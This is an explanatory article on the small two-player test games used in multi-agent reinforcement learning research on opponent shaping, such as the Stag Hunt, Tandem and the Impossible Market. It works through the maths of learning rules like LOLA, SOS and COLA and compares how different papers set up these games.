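# Tandem, the Ultimatum Game, the Eagle Game and other small test games for multi-agent reinforcement learning

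## What these games are and the ideas needed to read them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Each agent receives a numerical payoff and changes its behaviour to increase it. This is difficult because each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing too. To study this problem, researchers often use very small games with two players, one or a few adjustable numbers for each player, and payoffs that fit in a line of algebra or a two-by-two table.

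*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses three of these games. In Tandem, which comes from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018), two cyclists facing opposite ways each decide how hard to pedal. In the two-choice Ultimatum Game, one player offers a fair or an unfair split of ten dollars, and the other may refuse the unfair one. Economists have run versions of this game on people since the bargaining experiments of Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, and *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) used the two-choice version to compare learning rules. Levi and colleagues added the Eagle Game, a two-by-two game in which both players do worse by aiming for equal payoffs than by aiming to raise the lower payoff.

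All three belong to research on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its updates partly to influence how the other agent learns. Researchers call the other agent an "opponent" by convention, though the two may well want the same thing.

### Why the games are so small

When each player has only one parameter, the equilibria can be found by search. Levi and colleagues find each player's best strategy by grid search, trying every value on a fine grid, and note that this becomes impractical when strategies have many dimensions. With two players, the whole course of learning can also be plotted on a plane. The plot is usually a phase portrait, in which arrows show how a learning rule changes the players' parameters from each point. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, includes tools for drawing phase portraits.

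Small games help most with diagnosing failures. When two large neural networks learn to play badly against each other, the cause may be noisy gradient estimates, poor exploration, the network's design or the learning rule. Tandem has none of the first three problems, so any failure must come from the rule. Letcher and colleagues could write out one rule's update in full, see that it was not zero at the game's equilibria, and identify the single term responsible.

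Shrinking a game can also remove what made it hard. The standard example of a larger test is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any one round by defecting, but both do badly if both defect. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses a two-parameter version to make some of the game's difficulties visible. But the matrix that governs learning near a solution has only real eigenvalues in this version, so it cannot reproduce the spiralling that complex eigenvalues produce in the full game.

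### One table, and what counts as a solution

The Stag Hunt is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two hunters each go after stag, which takes both of them to catch, or hare, which either can catch alone. These are the payoffs that Levi and colleagues use, with the row player's first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

This is a general-sum game, meaning the players' interests neither fully conflict nor fully agree. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Stag/Stag is one, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 10 to 8. Hare/Hare is another, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 5 to 1. Hare/Hare is also Pareto-dominated, meaning another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Two learners can therefore reach an equilibrium and still earn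 5 each when they could have earned 10.

Now let each player control a probability, with *x* the row player's chance of hunting stag and *y* the column player's. The expected payoffs are

$$V_1 = 6xy - 4x + 3y + 5, \qquad V_2 = 6xy + 3x - 4y + 5.$$

The table is now a differentiable game, in which each player controls real-valued parameters and every payoff is a smooth function of all of them. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) set out the framework, and Letcher and colleagues adapted its definition. In practice the parameter is often θ, the log-odds of the probability *x*, with *x* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so every real θ gives a valid probability.

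Player 1's own gradient, the rate at which *V*₁ rises with *x*, is 6*y* − 4, and Player 2's is 6*x* − 4. Both are zero at *x* = *y* = 2/3, a third Nash equilibrium, where each player's expected payoff is 7. Learners will not stay there, because if both slightly raise their probability of playing Stag, both gradients turn positive and the pair moves towards Stag/Stag. If both lower it, they end at Hare/Hare.

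For this reason Letcher and colleagues prefer a different target, the stable fixed point. This is a point where every player's own gradient is zero and where a second-order condition also holds. Stack the two gradients into one vector ξ = (∇₁*V*₁, ∇₂*V*₂) and let *H* be the matrix of its derivatives. The condition is that *v*ᵀ*Hv* ≤ 0 for every direction *v*. (For papers that use losses, where lower is better, the sign flips.) At the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt,

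$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the direction (1, 1) gives 12, so the point fails. It is a saddle. The idea is to carry over the notion of a local optimum from ordinary optimisation, where a point with zero gradient may also turn out to be a saddle.

The analogy is imperfect because the test uses only second derivatives at the point itself, so a point can pass without being a Nash equilibrium. Also, the two pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt sit at corners of the square, where the gradients are not zero but push against the edge. With log-odds parameters, a learner approaches the corner without ever reaching it, and researchers count that as convergence. Simple learners may also fail to reach a point that is "stable" in this sense. For example, if *V*₁ = *xy* and *V*₂ = −*xy*, the origin passes the test because *v*ᵀ*Hv* is zero in every direction. But if both players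 follow their own gradients with step size δ, their squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + δ² at every step, and they spiral outwards.

### How the learners update

The two players' parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients with respect to them are ∇₁ and ∇₂, and δ is the size of a player's own step. The look-ahead rate η is the step size a player assumes the other will use, which may differ from the size the other actually uses. Each rule is written from player 1's perspective.

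A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the other agent stood still:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

LookAhead, which goes back to Zhang and Lesser in 2010, evaluates the same gradient at the place where the other agent is about to be:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \hat\theta_2), \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2) \text{ held constant.}$$

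That small change stops the outward spiral. With δ = η = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin shrinks by about 1 per cent per step, whereas for naive learners it grows by 1 per cent.

The rule that started opponent shaping is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In its exact form it looks almost the same as LookAhead, except that the gradient now runs through the other agent's assumed step as well:

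$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1\Big[V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

A LOLA learner therefore accounts for how its own change would alter the other agent's next step. Letcher and colleagues object that this influence is fictitious within a single round, because the other agent cannot see the new θ₁ until the next round. LOLA still helps in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners arrive at tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), while pairs of naive learners mostly defect.

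Taylor LOLA replaces the bracket by its first-order approximation. This is also where the rule comes apart into the three pieces that Hutter labels. Writing ∇₁₂*V* for the matrix of mixed second derivatives, the gradient that player 1 follows is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 V_1}_{\text{naive}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{12} V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_2}_{\text{anticipate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{12} V_2)\,\nabla_2 V_1}_{\text{shape}}.$$

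The "anticipate" term corrects player 1's gradient for the move the other player is about to make. The "shape" term pushes player 1 towards points where the other player's next move will help player 1. To first order, LookAhead consists of the naive and anticipate terms. Foerster and colleagues' original LOLA consists of the naive and shape terms. Letcher and colleagues restored the anticipate term, and most later work does the same.

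The Stag Hunt shows how much this matters. Suppose both hunters choose stag half the time and η = 0.1. Player 1's naive term is 6(0.5) − 4 = −1. Player 2's gradient is also −1, so player 2 will move towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive for player 1. The anticipate term is therefore 0.1 × 6 × (−1) = −0.6. But each unit of *x* adds 6 to player 2's gradient, and each unit of *y* is worth 6 to player 1, so the shape term is 0.1 × 6 × 6 = 3.6.

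| Rule | Gradient at *x* = *y* = 0.5 | Moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.0 | Hare |
| LookAhead | −1.6 | Hare |
| LOLA without the anticipate term | +2.6 | Stag |
| LOLA with all three terms | +2.0 | Stag |
| SOS (described below, *a* = 0.5) | −0.8 | Hare |

If both players start with the same probability of playing Stag, two naive learners end at Stag/Stag only when that probability is above 2/3, while two LOLA learners with all three terms need it to be above only about 0.35. Shaping therefore lets more starting points lead to Stag/Stag, but not all of them. The phase portraits of Levi and colleagues agree, and show exact LOLA still reaching Hare/Hare from a sizeable area of starting points. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that LOLA and SOS learners tend to end at the worse equilibrium in a Stag Hunt with other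 payoffs.

Exact and Taylor LOLA give the same number here because *V*₁ is linear in *y*, but they can differ greatly in other games. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that at high look-ahead rates, Taylor LOLA learners crash and exact LOLA learners swerve. Chicken was the only game they tested where the two versions behaved differently.

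SOS, or Stable Opponent Shaping, is Letcher and colleagues' repair of LOLA. It keeps the LookAhead gradient whole and turns the shaping term up or down with a factor *p* between 0 and 1:

$$\xi_{\text{SOS}} = \xi_{\text{LookAhead}} + p\,S, \qquad S = \text{the shape term}.$$

At every step, two tests each give a value for *p*, and SOS uses the smaller. The first test applies if *S* points against the LookAhead gradient. It limits *p* to at most *a*‖ξ_LookAhead‖² / |⟨*S*, ξ_LookAhead⟩|, with *a* a constant between 0 and 1, so that shaping can weaken the LookAhead direction but never reverse it. The second applies when the naive gradient ξ is shorter than a second constant *b*. It limits *p* to at most ‖ξ‖², so that shaping shrinks towards zero near a fixed point. With these tests, Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges locally to stable fixed points for small enough steps, provided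 *H* is invertible there. The Stag Hunt row shows a drawback of the first test, which reduces *p* to 0.22 when shaping alone would have moved the hunters towards stag. SOS also has two versions. Letcher and colleagues compute one *p* for all players, while Hutter lets each player compute its own, because a shared value presupposes coordination that competing agents would not have.

LOLA and SOS have a further oddity, which is that each learner models the other as naive even when the other is running the same algorithm. COLA, or Consistent LOLA, looks for a pair of update rules *f*₁ and *f*₂ that predict each other correctly:

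$$f_1 = \eta\,\nabla_1\big[V_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + f_2)\big], \qquad f_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2\big[V_2(\theta_1 + f_1,\, \theta_2)\big].$$

Willi and colleagues train two neural networks to make the two sides of these equations match across a region of the parameter space, then let the players learn with the resulting rules. An alternative is to nest the assumptions (a LOLA learner assumes the other player is a LOLA learner who assumes a naive opponent, and so on), but this may not converge, and in Tandem it diverges at η = 1. Willi and colleagues also found a fully consistent pair of rules for Tandem that preserves none of the stable fixed points. This disproved a common suspicion that LOLA misses those points because its model of the other player is wrong.

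Readers who go to the original papers will meet these formulas in clashing notation:

| Source | Players' objective | Own step | Look-ahead rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | raise payoff | δ | η |
| Letcher and colleagues | lower loss | α | α |
| Hutter | raise payoff | δ | η |
| Willi and colleagues | lower loss | α | α |
| Levi and colleagues | raise payoff | η | α |

The term "exact" can also mislead. Foerster and colleagues use it to mean that the agents have true gradients instead of estimates from sampled play, but their "exact" LOLA is still a Taylor approximation.

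There are newer methods than these shaping rules. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three limits of LOLA: it assumes knowledge of how the other agent learns, relies on noisy higher-order derivatives, and looks only one step ahead. A second family, which began with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), learns how to shape from many episodes of play and needs no differentiable model of the opponent, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains. LOLA remains the point of reference. For example, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) derives its own method and LOLA as two cases of one theorem.

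### Leaders, followers and what a player aims at

LOLA assumes that the other agent will take one small step in response. A Stackelberg strategy takes the same assumption to its limit: it is the best strategy for a player who assumes that the other will see it and respond optimally. If *y*\*(*x*) is player 2's best reply to *x*, then

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y V_2(x,y), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x V_1\big(x,\, y^*(x)\big),$$

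and player 2's strategy *y*\* follows by swapping the roles. In the Stag Hunt a player who leads with stag can expect stag in reply and a payoff of 10; leading with hare brings 5. So the Stackelberg strategy is stag.

The Stackelberg profile is the outcome when both players use Stackelberg strategies at once. It differs from a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player leads and the other follows. In the Stag Hunt, having both players lead does no harm, because the profile is Stag/Stag. In Chicken, with the payoffs of Levi and colleagues, each driver goes straight, expecting the other to swerve and expecting to receive +1, but each receives −100. Researchers call it arrogance when an agent acts as if the other will give way while the other is acting on the same assumption. Levi and colleagues call a game "non-coincidental" when its Stackelberg profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

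Levi and colleagues also argue that the update rules above are approximate ways of computing a Stackelberg strategy. Replacing the other player's best reply with one gradient step, and one's own maximisation with another, gives exact LOLA. Also ignoring how the reply depends on one's own move gives LookAhead. The argument is persuasive for LOLA, and it explains why a pair of LOLA learners might fail in the games where two leaders fail. It is weaker for LookAhead, because a leader relies on the dependence that LookAhead ignores. They first include SOS among the approximations but later place it outside their framework.

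Their remedy is to keep the assumption of a self-interested reply but change what the leader maximises. They use three objectives:

$$w_{\text{greedy}} = V_1, \qquad w_{\text{egalitarian}} = \min(V_1, V_2), \qquad w_{\text{fairness}} = -\,|V_1 - V_2|.$$

The greedy objective is one's own payoff, and maximising it yields the Stackelberg strategy. The egalitarian objective is the lower of the two payoffs. The fairness objective measures how close the two payoffs are, regardless of their size, and its best value is zero. In the Stag Hunt, Stag/Stag (10) ranks above Hare/Hare (5) under the egalitarian objective, but both score zero on fairness.

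The last two objectives compare one player's payoff with the other's, so they depend on the units. Doubling player 2's payoffs throughout the Stag Hunt leaves the best replies and the equilibria unchanged. But Stag/Stag now pays 10 and 20, Hare/Hare pays 5 and 10, and Hare/Hare scores better on the fairness objective. Levi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer rescaled versions, which require solving for both players' Stackelberg strategies first.

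### Test cases without an official suite

Tandem, the two-choice Ultimatum Game and the Eagle Game are examples that researchers chose or invented to make a point in a particular paper. They have no official suite, leaderboard or fixed protocol, and each later group has picked its own set. Willi and colleagues used Tandem and two other polynomial games, along with the Ultimatum Game, Matching Pennies, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Of these, Qiao and colleagues kept only Tandem, the Ultimatum Game, Matching Pennies and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and they added the Stag Hunt and a "Stackelberg Leader" game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used none of Tandem, the Ultimatum Game or the Eagle Game.

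Procedures vary as much as the choice of games. For Tandem, Letcher and colleagues averaged over 300 runs, Hutter over 100 and Willi and colleagues over 10. With no common record of scores, Lee and colleagues re-ran every competing method before comparing it with their own. They left out two that did not pass their reproduction checks, and a third matched its published results only when they used its released code instead of the formula in its paper.

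## Choosing a game for the question being asked

Each small game contains only one or two of the difficulties that learning agents meet. A learner can play Matching Pennies perfectly and still be unable to cooperate, because the game gives players no way to benefit from cooperating. A learner can also fail in a game where every sensible learner fails. Researchers can sort most of the games in use by answering four questions about the payoffs before running any agents.

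### Does the game have an equilibrium?

Most tests take it for granted that the learners have somewhere to settle. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a game where they do not, which Levi and colleagues later named the Impossible Market. Each player picks a real number, and the payoffs are

$$V_1 = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^6}{6} - xy - \frac14\left(\frac{y^4}{1+x^2} - \frac{x^4}{1+y^2}\right),$$

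$$V_2 = \frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^6}{6} + xy + \frac14\left(\frac{y^4}{1+x^2} - \frac{x^4}{1+y^2}\right).$$

The sixth-power terms heavily penalize large numbers, so the players have a strong incentive to stay near zero. But both gradients are zero only at the origin, where each player can increase their payoff by moving in either direction, so no pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium.

A learning rule can therefore only diverge to infinitely bad payoffs, settle at the bottom of the valley, stop at a point where some player could still improve, or keep moving forever. Letcher calls a rule "reasonable" if it avoids the second and third outcomes, so no reasonable rule converges in this game. Failure to converge here is not a flaw in naive learning or exact LOLA, which both circle in the phase portraits of Levi and colleagues.

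Levi and colleagues did find a rule that converges. They call it SaGa, because it uses *sa*mpling to predict the other player's reply and *g*radient *a*scent for its own move. It is LookAhead with a random search in place of the other player's assumed gradient step:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \hat\theta_2), \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \text{the best for } V_2 \text{ among } N \text{ random variations of } \theta_2.$$

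Two SaGa learners settle at the origin because player 1's gradient points back toward zero from either side. When *x* is slightly above zero, player 2's best reply is about 1.27, and player 1's gradient against it points down. When *x* is slightly below zero, the best reply changes to about −1.27 and the gradient points up.

Whether settling at the origin counts as a success depends on the criterion. The origin is the Stackelberg profile and gives each player 0, while the payoffs of circling learners periodically fall below −1. Even if one player leaves for a best reply, the other still gets −0.654. Each leader expects that −0.654 but receives 0, so this is a rare game in which both players benefit from mutual arrogance. But Letcher's definition rules out the origin as a place to settle, since both players would gain from even the smallest move. The Impossible Market is useful for seeing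 what a learner does when there is no solution, but it is a poor basis for ranking learners.

Other games have an equilibrium, but only one in which the players randomise. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. If *p* and *q* are their probabilities of heads, then

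$$V_1 = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(q - \tfrac12\right), \qquad V_2 = -V_1.$$

Without the factor of 4 and the limits at 0 and 1, this game is the earlier spiralling example, *V*₁ = *xy* and *V*₂ = −*xy*, called the Hamiltonian game. Willi and colleagues swap the signs, which only reverses the direction of the spiral. Both games isolate cycling, but the Hamiltonian game shows it more clearly because it has no limits to stop a diverging learner.

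The average payoff is a bad measure of convergence in either game. Qiao and colleagues ran four methods on Matching Pennies 100 times each, and all four scored 0.00 for both players. Players that circle the equilibrium also average about zero, so those scores alone do not show that the players converged. Willi and colleagues measured how much the payoffs varied from one learning step to the next, which distinguishes circling from convergence.

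The Awkward Game of Levi and colleagues also has only a mixed equilibrium, but its total payoff varies:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 2, 5 | 4, 2 |

The names of the moves mean little here. Starting from Cooperate/Cooperate, the column player wants to switch, then the row player, then the column player again, then the row player, which returns them to Cooperate/Cooperate. To find the equilibrium, let *p* and *q* be the row and column players' probabilities of cooperating. The column player is indifferent when 5 − 4*p* = 2 + *p*, so *p* = 3/5. The row player is indifferent when 1 + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*, so *q* = 3/4. At equilibrium, the expected payoffs are 2.5 for the row player and 2.6 for the column player.

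Both players could do better than they do at the equilibrium. If the row player always defects and the column player cooperates half the time, they get 3 and 3.5 respectively, but the column player would then want to always cooperate. So a pair that converges to the equilibrium stops cycling but still ends at a Pareto-dominated outcome. Leading does not help either, since the Stackelberg profile coincides with the equilibrium, up to the spacing of the search grid. A column player who leads expects 4.25 but gets 2.6.

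The Awkward Game also exposes a weakness in the definition of a stable fixed point. At its equilibrium,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the direction (1, −1) gives +1, so the point fails the test. The convergence theorems of Letcher and colleagues therefore do not cover it, although two LookAhead learners with small steps do spiral into it. Multiplying the column player's payoffs by 4/5 would make the point pass without changing anyone's incentives.

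### If there are several equilibria, do both players prefer the same one?

When the players prefer different equilibria, the game tests bargaining. Chicken is an example, and so is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but each favours a different composer. When both players prefer the same equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt, the only obstacle to reaching it is doubt about what the other player will do.

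Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, give a simple way to put numbers on this. They define greed as what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear as what a player saves by defecting against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. In the Stag Hunt of Levi and colleagues, greed is 8 − 10 = −2 and fear is 5 − 1 = 4. A hunter should go after stag only if the partner will do so with a probability above

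$$p^* = \frac{\text{fear}}{\text{fear} - \text{greed}} = \frac{4}{4 + 2} = \frac23.$$

This is the mixed equilibrium and tipping point found earlier.

In the Stag Hunt, a learner can reason as a leader, correctly predicting that its partner will give a best reply, and still end up hunting hare. Let *x* be the probability that player 1 hunts stag. Below *x* = 2/3 the partner hunts hare, and player 1's payoff is 5 − 4*x*, which falls as *x* rises. At 2/3 the partner switches to stag, and player 1's payoff jumps from 2.33 to 9.33, then rises to 10 at *x* = 1. A learner that starts below 2/3 and follows the gradient therefore lowers *x* and moves away from the higher payoffs.

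Levi and colleagues designed a second rule, SaSa, to get past this by sampling both players' moves. Player 1 samples *M* random variations of its own strategy. For each one, it samples *N* replies and assumes that the partner will choose the reply that is best for the partner. It then moves a fraction δ of the way towards the variation that gives it the highest payoff. If one of the variations lands above 2/3, the learner discovers that payoffs are higher there. In their phase portraits, pairs of SaSa learners consistently reach Stag/Stag, while pairs of exact LOLA learners do not. Like LOLA, SaSa needs to know the partner's payoffs. It also needs enough samples to search the strategy space, which gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

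Stag is not always the better strategy to learn. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), more risk-averse agents settled on hare and earned less in self-play, but they kept most of their payoff when the partner behaved erratically. Less risk-averse agents settled on stag and lost heavily with the same partner.

### One name, several games

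Stag Hunt games share a pattern of payoffs, but the numbers vary between papers. The payoff for hunting stag alone is 1 in Levi and colleagues and −10 in Qiao and colleagues. The other payoffs in Qiao and colleagues are 4 for stag together, 3 for hare alone and 1 for hare together, so greed is −1 and fear is 11. This makes *p*\* 11/12, compared with 2/3 in Levi and colleagues. A player who is 80 per cent sure that the partner will hunt stag should therefore choose stag in the Levi game and hare in the Qiao game.

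The effect on learners is larger still. Two naive learners that adjust their probabilities directly and in small steps reach stag exactly when the average of their starting probabilities is above *p*\*. If starting points are drawn uniformly from the whole square, the share that reaches stag is 2(1 − *p*\*)² whenever *p*\* is at least one half, which gives 22 per cent for the first game and 1.4 per cent for the second.

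Other researchers have also varied the payoff for hunting alone. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses values of −2, −6 and −10. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) went down to −100 in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses 0, the mildest of these payoffs.

| Source | Stag together | Stag alone | Hare alone | Hare together | *p*\* | Share of starts reaching stag |
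|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing Strategic Dynamics* | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Levi and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2/3 | 22% |
| *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, mildest setting | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 12.5% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 4 | −10 | 3 | 1 | 11/12 | 1.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, harshest setting | 4 | −100 | 3 | 1 | 101/102 | 0.02% |

The last column is calculated for naive learners, but experimental results are consistent with it. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, three methods reached stag in all 30 runs. Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the lone hunter's payoff fell. To address this, Tang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on many versions of the game with random payoffs, then kept the pair that did best in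 the original. They proved that training on *N* such versions finds stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, which is over 99 per cent when *N* is 10.

The payoffs also matter when interpreting the finding that LOLA and SOS end at the worse equilibrium in the Stag Hunt of Qiao and colleagues, where each player averaged 0.90. With both hunters at one half and η = 0.1, LOLA moves towards stag under the payoffs of Levi and colleagues, where its full gradient is +2.0. From the same point, it moves towards hare under those of Qiao and colleagues, where the naive term of −5, the anticipate term of −6 and the shape term of +9.6 sum to −1.4.

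Starting points matter as much. Baumann and colleagues report that simple gradient learners fail to cooperate in their Stag Hunt unless an outside agent adds incentives. In that game *p*\* is 1/2, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives each player's starting probability of cooperation as 0.25. Because 0.25 is below *p*\*, simple gradient learners could only have ended up hunting hare without those incentives.

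*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) sorts all two-by-two games into 15 types by their best replies. A game's type is a good guide to which equilibria it has, but not to how often learning reaches each one. Every Stag Hunt in the table with *p*\* between 0 and 1 has the same pattern of best replies, yet the share of starts that reach stag ranges from a half to one in five thousand. Anyone reporting a result should therefore include the payoffs and the starting distribution.

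### Does the total payoff change, or only its division?

In Matching Pennies and the Hamiltonian game, the players' payoffs always sum to zero, so no outcome is more cooperative than another. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs used by Levi and colleagues, the total ranges from 9 to 20 and the two good outcomes split it equally, so the average payoff is a fair summary. When equilibria have the same total and differ only in who gets more, as in the Eagle Game, an average hides the difference that the game tests, so both payoffs should appear separately.

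The Stackelberg Leader Game, which Qiao and colleagues take from the economists van Damme and Hurkens, has a single equilibrium and a better outcome elsewhere:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

This game isolates the value of committing first. Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and the column player then prefers Left, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player could commit to Up and let the column player see it, the column player would choose Right, and they would get 3 and 2 respectively.

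Over 100 runs, Qiao and colleagues found that LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent (CGD, a method for finding equilibria in competitive games) all stayed at payoffs of about 2 and 1. Their own method, preference-based opponent shaping, reached 3 and 2. It adds a multiple of the other player's payoff to each player's objective and learns how large the multiple should be. The outcome is better, but the improvement comes from changing what the players want. If the row player values both payoffs equally, Up is the better reply to Right, and no commitment is necessary.

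A self-interested leader can do better than 3 and 2, because the column player still prefers Right as long as the row player goes Up more than a third of the time. By going Up just over a third of the time, the row player gets almost 3.67 and leaves the column player about 0.67, less than it had at the equilibrium. The leader's best outcome is 3 and 2 only if it cannot randomise, and in these experiments it can, because the parameters are probabilities. A researcher should therefore look for 3.67 for the row player when testing for leadership, and for 3 and 2 when testing for mutual benefit.

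### Can a player punish?

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing a player does can depend on what the other did. Repetition changes this. The usual payoffs per round are

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

and a discount factor γ, commonly 0.96, makes each round count slightly less than the one before. Each player has five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

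Baumann describes how this makes cooperation stable, because the expectation that the other player will defect later in return outweighs the temptation to defect now. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection raises a player's payoff by 1 immediately and lowers it by 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if 2γ is less than 1, which is not the case with γ = 0.96. But two players who always defect are also at an equilibrium, so the game tests whether learners find reciprocity when they could settle for the lower payoff of mutual defection.

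Letcher and colleagues ran this test on six learning rules. They started each player's probabilities at random around one half, set γ to 0.96 and both δ and η to 1, and averaged payoffs over 300 runs. LOLA and SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned close to −1 per round, the payoff for steady cooperation. Naive learning, LookAhead, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment mostly defected. The last two aim at stable convergence and do no shaping. The comparison with LookAhead is the most informative, because LOLA differs from it only in the shape term. It suggests that to reach cooperation, a learner must try to influence the other player's next step as well as predict it.

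The evidence that the learners had found tit-for-tat comes from their learned probabilities, which Letcher and colleagues plotted for 50 runs. Players cooperated after the other cooperated and defected after the other defected. The payoffs alone would not have established this, since two players who cooperate unconditionally also earn −1. Willi and colleagues found that COLA learners came close to the best possible total even though their strategy only roughly resembled tit-for-tat.

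The ability to punish also allows exploitation. Levi and colleagues paired a SaSa learner with a naive learner for 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials. SaSa finished with −0.73 per round, better than mutual cooperation, while the naive learner got −1.98, barely better than mutual defection. They suggest that SaSa had learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the benefit. A high score for one player in this game is therefore not evidence of cooperation.

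Some simplified versions of a game build in the strategy that the learner is supposed to discover. Levi and colleagues also use a version in which each player controls a single number that blends "always defect" with tit-for-tat. This is easy to plot, but a learner that ends at tit-for-tat has selected a reciprocal strategy it was given rather than discovered one.

Players can also respond to each other without repeated rounds. Hutter let agents predict each other's move within a single round, and pairs of opponent-aware learners then reached mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can punish an unfair offer by refusing it. None of these games can show how cooperation works in larger groups. Baumann points out that groups introduce other mechanisms, such as reputation among third parties, and other failures, such as overuse of a shared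 resource.

### The games side by side

This section lists two-by-two payoffs from left to right, top row first. In the Ultimatum Game, *p* is the chance of a fair offer and *q* is the chance that the second player accepts an unfair one.

| Game | Payoffs | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, −1; −3, 0; 0, −3; −2, −2, repeated with γ = 0.96 | Reciprocity | Cooperation in groups larger than two |
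| Stag Hunt | 10, 10; 1, 8; 8, 1; 5, 5 (mild) or 4, 4; −10, 3; 3, −10; 1, 1 (risky) | Risk in coordinating | How players settle a conflict over who gets more |
| Matching Pennies | 1, −1; −1, 1; −1, 1; 1, −1 | Cycling around a mixed equilibrium | Anything about cooperation, since the total is always zero |
| Hamiltonian game | *V*₁ = *xy*, *V*₂ = −*xy* | Cycling with no edges to stop it | Anything about cooperation, for the same reason |
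| Awkward Game | 3, 1; 1, 3; 2, 5; 4, 2 | Cycling when the total also varies | How learners choose between equilibria |
| Impossible Market | The two formulas given earlier | Behaviour when no equilibrium exists | That a learner which keeps cycling is faulty |
| Stackelberg Leader Game | 1, 0; 3, 2; 2, 1; 4, 0 | The value of committing first | From payoffs alone, whether agents led or simply cared about each other's payoff |
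| Tandem | *V*₁ = 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)², *V*₂ = 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)² | Whether a learner pushes too hard | Reciprocity, since players have no memory |
| Two-choice Ultimatum Game | *V*₁ = 5*p* + 8(1 − *p*)*q*, *V*₂ = 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*q* | How players divide a gain when one can refuse | Haggling, since only two offers exist |
| Eagle Game | 4, 1; −4, −1; −2, −3; 2, 3 | Which idea of a good outcome an agent pursues | Whether the same objective works best in other games |

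## Tandem: testing whether a learner pushes too hard

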